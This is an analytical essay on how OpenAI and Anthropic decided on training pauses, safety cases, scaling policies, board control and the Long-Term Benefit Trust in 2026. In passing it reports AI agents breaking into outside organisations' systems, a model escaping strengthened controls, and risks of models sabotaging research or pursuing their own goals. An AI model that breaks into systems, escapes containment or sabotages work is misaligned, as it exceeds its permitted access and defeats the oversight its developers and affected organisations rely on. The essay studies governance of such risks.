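On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases.

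Suppose the lab that built Heron, the invented model from the first section, wants to continue training it. The team might claim that Heron cannot cause serious harm outside the company during this run. It would support this with narrower claims, for example that Heron cannot reach the internet and that staff would notice and stop it if it tried. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of attacks on the training environment or the time it took to halt a test run. A reviewer could then look for the weakest claim. A similar argument for OpenAI's August restart would have had to justify every connection the company left open, and someone might have objected to one of them.

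The main advantage of requiring a safety case is that the run can't proceed until someone has made the case and a reviewer has approved it, whereas a reviewer who can only refuse has to step in to stop the run. But the reviewer still needs the authority to reject the case. If the team that wants to continue writes it and the team's own manager accepts it, the lab has documented its reasoning better without changing who decides.

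OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and its guidelines "initial". The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI restarted training three days after publishing them, and it is unclear whether it had the kind of document for that restart that it had just described as necessary.

By 18 November the idea had become part of a wider process. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each stage. During research, the main protection is containment. Once staff use a model, it may get access to the wider internet and the company's messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by customers. ITHome reports that OpenAI expects the demand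 for stronger evidence during training to slow its releases.

Reviews at every stage would close much of the gap that the July breach exposed, since they would cover a research model that no customer will ever use. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording could let some public releases bypass the group, but it might also extend the group's reach to research and many internal uses, which the 2025 framework did not routinely send to it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating which reviews must go to the group and who decides about the rest. If the executive responsible for a model decides, that executive will control which of the remaining cases the group sees.

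### Did the system work?

OpenAI held back valuable models at a cost to its business, sometimes without waiting for an accident. Test results led to both Astra's Critical rating and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned flagship, from customers while OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic. These decisions are evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins.

OpenAI's sacrifices were limited, however. The pauses for which it gave dates or a length lasted two weeks and 11 days, and the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra arrived within two months. Bloomberg reported in November that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would hold back a model for a year or let a rival overtake it.

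Both pauses of reinforcement learning followed a failure. The August pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the September pause came after a model escaped the controls that OpenAI had strengthened in August. A system that certifies decisions well should catch more of these problems beforehand. However, prevention is much harder to see from outside than failure, and staff may have quietly changed or dropped some runs.

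The incidents explain OpenAI's two pauses better than political pressure does. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both pauses had ended by then. However, OpenAI faced bad publicity from July onwards, and a timeline cannot separate a company's concern about safety from its concern about its reputation. Political pressure probably had more influence on the November announcements. When OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors, it linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

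These decisions do not show whether the safety bodies are independent of management. That would take a known disagreement, such as a release that management wanted and the committee stopped, or advice that the chief executive rejected. In each case management announced the restraint, and there is no public sign that it wanted anything else. The two delays that Kolter described in court are not evidence of disagreement over these decisions, because he testified in May, before any of them were made.

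OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the July breach. This is the committee's only role in this account, and it is different from approving a run or a release.

OpenAI's failure to name the bodies is only weak evidence that they were inactive. Companies seldom publish internal advice, and lawyers may have advised against it while investigations were under way. Still, if the committee had approved Astra's release, OpenAI could easily have said so, and that would have helped it answer Bonta's accusation. The California case may eventually reveal what the posts left out, as Musk's lawsuit did for the events of November 2023. Until then, the fairest conclusion is that OpenAI's management was willing to hold back its models in 2026, and that nobody outside the company knows whether the advisory group or the committee could have forced it to.

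## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive

OpenAI's 2026 posts seldom revealed who had approved a decision. Under Anthropic's written rules, two people together certify the company's scaling decisions: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who runs its frontier safety framework. On paper, the officer has more authority than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only recommend. But how much that authority matters depends on what the two have to decide, which Anthropic changed in February 2026.

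### How a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's released models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those covered in earlier reports.

Specialists on Anthropic's staff assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments go to Amodei and the officer, who "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the staff's criticisms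 to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Passing on the criticisms is a good feature, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has no equivalent. The directors read them after the decision, though.

Amodei and the officer cannot always decide alone. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if marginal risk analysis (the argument that other developers' models already pose much the same danger) plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the role was major. The officer's job includes interpreting the policy, so presumably the officer decides this and can affect whether the board and the trust must give their approval.

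Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Suppose it had built Heron, the invented model from the first section, and finished it five weeks after publishing a report. The officer would approve its release under a separate duty, and Anthropic would publish an analysis of its risks if Heron was significantly more capable than the models already analysed. But the rule about promptly sending decisions and criticisms to the board applies to Risk Reports, so directors might not see the staff's objections to Heron for months. If engineers had been using a riskier Heron internally in the meantime, the next report would have to explain how the company decided to allow this and whether that decision still looked reasonable.

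The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto. However, the officer is an employee, and the policy has no fixed term for the role, no procedure for appointment or removal, and no requirement to tell the board if the chief executive or the officer objected.

### The officer's duties

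Anthropic lists six duties, and notes that there may be others:

- proposing updates to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible violations
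- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

The same person therefore helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them to particular models and hears complaints about breaches. A single officer who knows the policy well can act quickly and cannot blame a committee for a bad decision. But an officer who finds a requirement inconvenient can propose changing it or interpret it loosely. The board must approve changes to the text, but its approval is not needed for interpretations.

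Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post. Sam McCandlish was the officer for the policy's first year, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Anthropic does not name the current officer in the 2026 policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described the "CSO" and the chief executive as veto points under the new rules, which suggests that Kaplan still held the post in April 2026. Whether he still holds it is unconfirmed.

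In Schuett's terms, Kaplan was both one of the builders and the person meant to challenge them. A senior scientist can tell when a test is weak, and a chief executive cannot easily ignore a co-founder. But both people who had to approve a model were leaders of the company that wanted to build it, and founders hold shares in the company. A risk officer from outside the research organisation would have had less influence over colleagues but also less reason to hope that a model would pass.

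### From a promise to a judgement

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy. These are the changes that matter most for how it decides:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets safety levels and a promise to pause without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a case-by-case argument; gives the officer more duties |
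| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral promise to pause; introduces Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
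| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; lets fewer staff see unredacted reports |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2 gave the company more freedom in how it tested and protected models but kept the commitment not to train or deploy them without adequate safeguards. Under either version, an officer had to decide whether a model had reached a certain level and whether the matching safeguards were in place. Both decisions could be hard, but if the officer decided the safeguards were not in place, the company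 had to stop.

Version 3 instead requires the Risk Report to explain whether, and if so why, Anthropic believes the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits". A model can pose a serious risk and still pass if its expected benefits are large enough. The company has promised to acknowledge when a model's risks are significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small.

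The benefits are harder to check than the safeguards were. In his November essay, Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards by showing that responsible practices are possible, and that this works better when the company is in the lead. He acknowledges a tension, since being ahead also speeds up the field. A chief executive with this view can sincerely count staying ahead as a benefit to the world. He may be right, but the same argument would favour proceeding in almost any close race.

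Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is a clear lead: Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other is a field of careful rivals. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does. (If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.)

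Suppose Heron could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff, and a careless rival was two months behind. Neither duty to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not have clear evidence that nobody would soon catch up and could not claim that all its competitors were careful. People outside the industry might most want development slowed in a close race with at least one careless company, but the policy leaves the decision whether to delay to the judgement of Amodei and the officer, or of the board and trust if the case depends on marginal risk.

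Both duties also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic has concluded cross the threshold for automated AI research. The policy states no duty to delay a model below that threshold. Anthropic does promise to keep its protections against biological and chemical misuse at least as strong as they are now, and to "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover.

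### The dispute over unilateral promises

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

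In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, thezvi replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke a promise in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version from inside Anthropic, thought it had been a mistake to make specific commitments and preferred public goals. He had not worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments. thezvi answered that withdrawing a mistaken promise may be right but still has a downside.

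Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later listed the change among the decisions that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

I think the collective action argument is sound but supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. It justifies an exception for a race against careless rivals. Anthropic could have kept its general promise and required the board and the trust to approve any use of that exception, much as they must now approve decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk. Instead it kept the promise only in the two situations it listed. Anthropic might reply that a promise with an exception for the likeliest case isn't worth much, and that admitting this is more honest. But even a weak default affects who has to justify themselves. An executive who wanted to proceed without adequate safeguards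 used to have to ask for the rule to change. Now an employee who wants to stop has to argue that the risks exceed the benefits.

thezvi concluded that the central principle of version 3 was trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time and the main requirement is a "strong argument". He still expected the policy to influence what the company did. The best way to judge how far that trust is deserved is to look at what Anthropic decided under each version.

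### The lapses of 2023–24

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to four shortcomings. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks specified for measuring how well models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to leave the safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

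The missing techniques were the most serious of the four lapses. A dangerous ability may not appear if testers give a model only one attempt and no room to reason, so the model could pass a test it should have failed. Anthropic thought it had probably not underestimated its models' abilities by much, and concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

The company mostly responded by changing the rules. It doubled the interval between rounds of testing to six months, clarified the wording about replacement tasks and removed the fixed margin. It described a change in practice only for the missing techniques, saying it had started to track such gaps systematically. These changes may all have been improvements, since a rushed test every three months can be worse than a careful one every six. But the officer helps to propose changes to the policy, so the company can end a breach by rewriting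 the requirement, and the people who missed the requirement help decide whether to keep it.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list voluntarily. It wrote as a company throughout and did not say that the officer or anyone else had approved the departures.

### The insider standard and Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened an exemption in a footnote to its security rules. The old footnote had excused the company from having to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new one excused it from having to stop any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and the theft of model weights.

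Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that Opus 4's main danger was helping large numbers of people make biological or chemical weapons. Users were more likely to get around the safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model answer any forbidden question, than by obtaining stolen weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For AI research, the company worried more about a model sabotaging work from inside than about theft.

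The argument about weapons is reasonable on likelihood but less convincing on consequences, because Anthropic cannot recall stolen weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic also changed the standard only eight days before the first model had to meet it, which makes it hard to tell whether the company had corrected a drafting error or had found that it could not comply. If it had already intended to exclude these insiders, it could have done so months earlier, when no model depended on the answer.

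Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also criticized Anthropic for releasing Opus 4 without defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to providing that definition by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to later revisions. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's changelog that March, so the charge that it moved quietly is only partly fair. The stronger criticism is that it dropped the promise shortly before it fell due.

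Anthropic named no individual in its notice of the footnote change. Under the current rules, the board would have had to approve the change. Kaplan, then the officer, told *TIME* that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Within about a week, Anthropic relaxed one part of the standard and accepted that its new model had to meet the rest. That admission went against its commercial interest, since it was about to sell the model.

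### Could Claude do AI research?

The two certifiers have had the most difficulty determining whether Anthropic's models can automate AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic then had to produce a case explaining the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how Anthropic had reduced them.

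On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Some of those judgements came from its own staff. In the system card released with the model, Anthropic reported asking technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague.

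Asking employees was sensible, because people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But their employer's obligations depended on their answers, and they may also have disliked the idea that a model could do their job. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5, so a wrong answer mattered less. The notice gives the finding as "our determination", with no names.

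Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold, described in the first section, is met by models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or by a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The policy's separate section on misaligned systems covers some of the dangers the old threshold was meant to catch, and Anthropic concedes that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. Even so, the company replaced a threshold it was finding difficult to rule out with a much higher one.

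Anthropic defines a doubling in the rate of progress strictly. If computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The threshold may therefore never be crossed if AI triples the speed of research but a chip shortage holds back everything else.

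Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The July revision makes sense for that purpose, since steady progress is not runaway self-improvement. But a lab could hand most of its research to AI systems without crossing the threshold.

This distinction mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its category for accelerated AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the company's findings on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment, but objected to the finding on AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Given that estimate, thezvi thought Anthropic could not be confident in its finding.

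His objection is serious because 1.9 is very close to double, but two points complicate it. First, METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, though thezvi considers the two models fairly close in ability. Second, METR was probably comparing Anthropic's speed with what it would have been without AI, and if so, a factor of 1.9 does not by itself meet the threshold as revised in July. More generally, thezvi describes such findings as "a function of vibes", meaning that staff gather a lot of data and then form an impression, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

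Anthropic may since have reached the opposite conclusion about its models as a whole. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market listing, and a claim that its share prospectus had changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated AI development to "has met" it by 10 November. An AI system wrote the article from second-hand sources, so this is weak evidence. The two findings could be consistent if the prospectus referred to the newer internal model. If the report is right, Anthropic now has a "highly capable" model and its duties to delay could apply, but only if it also has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful.

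### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and did not make them generally available until June. In between, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that open access would have given attackers previously unknown ways into every major operating system and browser.

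Amodei cited this in his reply to Calvin as one of the costly things Anthropic had done for safety. He wrote that selling the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. He also conceded that the programme could have been better run. thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them, without specifying which.

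This is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will refuse a profitable release. It is weaker evidence for the policy, because the thresholds in version 3 cover biological and chemical weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. They therefore did not require Anthropic to withhold a model for being too good at hacking. The company seems to have used the general freedom to be cautious that it wrote into version 3.1 in April.

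Amodei and thezvi both describe the decision as Anthropic's, and neither mentions the officer. The rules for deployment decisions suggest that Amodei and the officer may well have approved it together. If so, the same two people who would have approved a release made the most expensive refusal in the company's history, and they could have chosen not to.

### The summer pauses and the January delay

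In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, these came after something had gone wrong. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic reported the pauses as a company decision, and it isn't clear what part the officer played.

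Anthropic wrote to Congress that those break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Calvin criticised the letter, which Anthropic later walked back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The explanation may have been partly true, since the tests were badly set up. But an officer who accepted it would have had much less reason to keep training paused than one who thought the models were at fault.

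Two weeks after the August post, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic first applied this to a major training run on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining until January as a precaution.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training. It was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei considered a delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American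 companies are often only a few months apart.

Some critics thought the delay would achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspected the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was not stopping. Lifland expected a larger effect from Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research. He thought this wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if it applied throughout the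 period when AI is taking over AI research.

These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and they measure only lost time. Anthropic wanted the weeks to improve security and alignment, which could make the next model less dangerous even if it arrived almost as soon. Lifland's estimate is still a useful check on the claim that the delay had a large downside. If the delay puts off new capabilities by a few days, Anthropic may not lose much of its position either.

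For certification, the timing of Amodei's delay matters more than its length. He held back a model before training began, when refusing is easiest, and made the start of training depend on progress on safeguards. That is closer to the original policy's approach than anything version 3 requires. But he announced both the standard and the decision, and as chief executive he can also approve the restart. Mathur credits the delay to Amodei and the company, without mentioning the officer, the board or the trust.

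In the same essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This is perhaps too strong, since Amodei has changed his mind about speed within a year. But a chief executive who founded a company on that belief is poorly placed to notice if it stops being true, so there is good reason to want an officer who does not share it.

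### Reporting a violation

If Amodei or the officer broke the policy, an employee would probably notice first. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of at least two recipients, the officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, document what it found and protect the employee from retaliation.

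The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If unsubstantiated reports were left out, investigators could keep a report from the board by dismissing it. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The policy has no matching rule for the chief executive. An employee who believed that Amodei had approved a model improperly could go to the officer, who shares the approval power with him, or to another executive, who probably works for him. Because Amodei is also a director, a rule that any board member could receive such a report would not be enough. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its separate, more detailed noncompliance policy to add more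 channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The simplest improvement would be to send reports about either certifier to a director who does not work for the company.

Employees also need enough information to report a problem. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the complete version. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

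The larger limit is that the channel covers only breaches of the policy. Under versions 1 and 2, an employee who learned that Heron was about to be trained without adequate safeguards could report a violation. Under version 3, an employee might have no violation to report, even if they thought the decision was badly wrong, because specialists had drafted the report, colleagues had criticised it, and Amodei and the officer had read everything and decided that the benefits justified the risks. The employee's best remaining option would be to object in the staff comments, which the board and the trust receive along with the decision.

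## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The staff's objections to a Risk Report also reach Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust can influence scaling decisions by choosing most of the company's directors and by using its direct powers over some Risk Reports.

For the trust's first three years, outsiders knew little about its legal terms. Anthropic disclosed more when it prepared to list its shares on Nasdaq and had to tell investors who would control the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the structure that takes effect with the share sale.

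### One share, most of the board

The trust holds one share of Class T stock. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder business, but its holder "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, whose seats are a majority of the board's authorised seats. One of the Class T seats was empty for months in 2026.

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei either; they can only choose directors who might do so.

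Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to company statements quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. When Anthropic announced one new trustee, it said that the existing trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic".

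This is a better arrangement than the one for OpenAI's advisory group, whose members need management to reappoint them. A trustee who displeases Amodei needs only the other trustees' votes to be reappointed. But management can still object to a candidate during the consultation, and a group that picks its own successors can drift from its purpose without anyone outside being able to correct it.

Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they gain nothing when its share price rises. They could still accept a fee for their work, but a fixed fee gives them a much weaker reason to approve a risky model than a block of shares would.

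### The founders' share

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic will have five classes of common stock, only one of which will be for sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose first members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
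| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. A later draft added the founders' single Class F share. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they cannot reach a majority, the share is generally voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

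The founders will hold a much larger share of the votes than of the stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founder holdings totaling about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and some shares that Amodei votes for others. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the top of the price range, $78 a share, would value the company at about $1.02 trillion, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. Those figures put the founders' stake at about 13%, but their Class F share alone outvotes everyone else on general matters.

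The Class F share ends only if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. That starts a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers.

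The founders' Class F share helps the trust because a fund that bought a large block of Class A shares, hoping to make Anthropic release models faster, could not win a general vote against the founders. The share does not let the founders elect Class T directors, but it gives votes to the executives whom the trust is supposed to restrain. Outside investors elected one director before the listing, but afterwards Founder LLC will normally decide every seat that the trust does not.

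The founders also gain some influence over nominations. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq would otherwise reserve for independent directors. The trust still has the final vote on its own directors, but if trustees relied on this committee for names, they would be choosing from a list that a founder helped draw up.

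### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If he is right, the trust's independence depends on the founders and employees it might need to oppose.

The front page of the prospectus, which summarises the share classes, does not show whether founders and employees can overrule the trust. The Class F share carries a vote on the directors "other than the Class T directors", so the founders cannot simply vote out the trust's directors. Employees can vote on "certain limited matters", which the page leaves to later chapters to detail and Popular AI describes as "specified protections". If founders and employees can overrule the trust, that power is probably one of these matters.

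Two readings of earlier versions of Anthropic's charter support different conclusions. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, a reference page checked by an AI model, reports two routes for changing the trust's terms from November 2025. One required 75% of the voting common stock held by founders, perhaps with further conditions, and the other required 85% of the voting power. The source is weak, but it suggests that the founders' consent mattered well before Class F existed.

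loops read the charter as amended in September 2026 and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent, plus large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that was not public at the time.

Mowshowitz was reading a newer document than either of these, and loops had expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before listing, so Mowshowitz's claim deserves more weight than the older readings. The claim is credible but unconfirmed, and it is a one-line takeaway that gives no percentage and does not explain what "overrule" means.

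How founders and employees would start the process matters as much as the percentage. Under Delaware law, a company's board normally has to propose a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it. If the founders and employees need such a change, the trust's directors could refuse to propose it, and the trust could replace any director who wavered. A clause that let founders and employees act without the board would threaten the trust far more, because they could remove its powers during a dispute.

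Requiring the employees' agreement is better than letting the founders act alone, but it may not be a reliable safeguard in a crisis. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023, and Anthropic's employees might do the same, especially if they thought the trustees were about to damage the company.

The prospectus also covers what happens if the trust loses its Class T stock. According to KSL, if the stock passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protects the purpose more than the trust, because directors chosen by a new holder would have the same duty to balance profit against the public good but could strike that balance quite differently.

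### Stopping a training run through the board

Suppose Amodei wants to spend six months training the invented model Heron, and the trustees think the company cannot yet protect it from theft. They have no vote on the run itself. To stop it by choosing directors, they would need to go through these steps:

1. Find out about the run. Anthropic sends the trust its approved Risk Reports, but Heron's training might start between two reports.
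2. Agree among themselves that the run should stop.
3. Persuade the Class T directors to raise it with the board. If four of the seven directors vote to stop, the board can order Amodei to do so.
4. If the directors refuse, remove them, find replacements and elect them.
5. Wait for the new majority to meet and give the order, and to replace Amodei if he does not obey.

With sympathetic directors, the trustees could get from the first step to an order in a few days. Without them it might take weeks, because it is hard to quickly find people who are qualified to sit on the board of a trillion-dollar company, have no conflicts of interest, and are willing to join during a fight with its founders. Heron would be learning the whole time. The trustees could shorten the delay by keeping a list of candidates who had already agreed to serve.

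In early October 2026 the third step could easily have failed. One of the board's seven seats was empty. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had elected. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis, the vote would have been three to three, and loops reports that the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have approved his own training run over the objections of all three directors the trust had elected. To prevent this, the trustees would have had to fill their empty board seat first, which they were free to do.

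The charter requires Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, so that its directors can try to prevent them. The examples given by loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. A similar warning before large training runs would address the first step on the list and would burden Anthropic very little.

Staff might also revolt over the board's order, though probably less readily than if the board dismissed a founder. If Amodei refused to obey, the directors would have to dismiss him or back down.

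### Stopping it through a Risk Report

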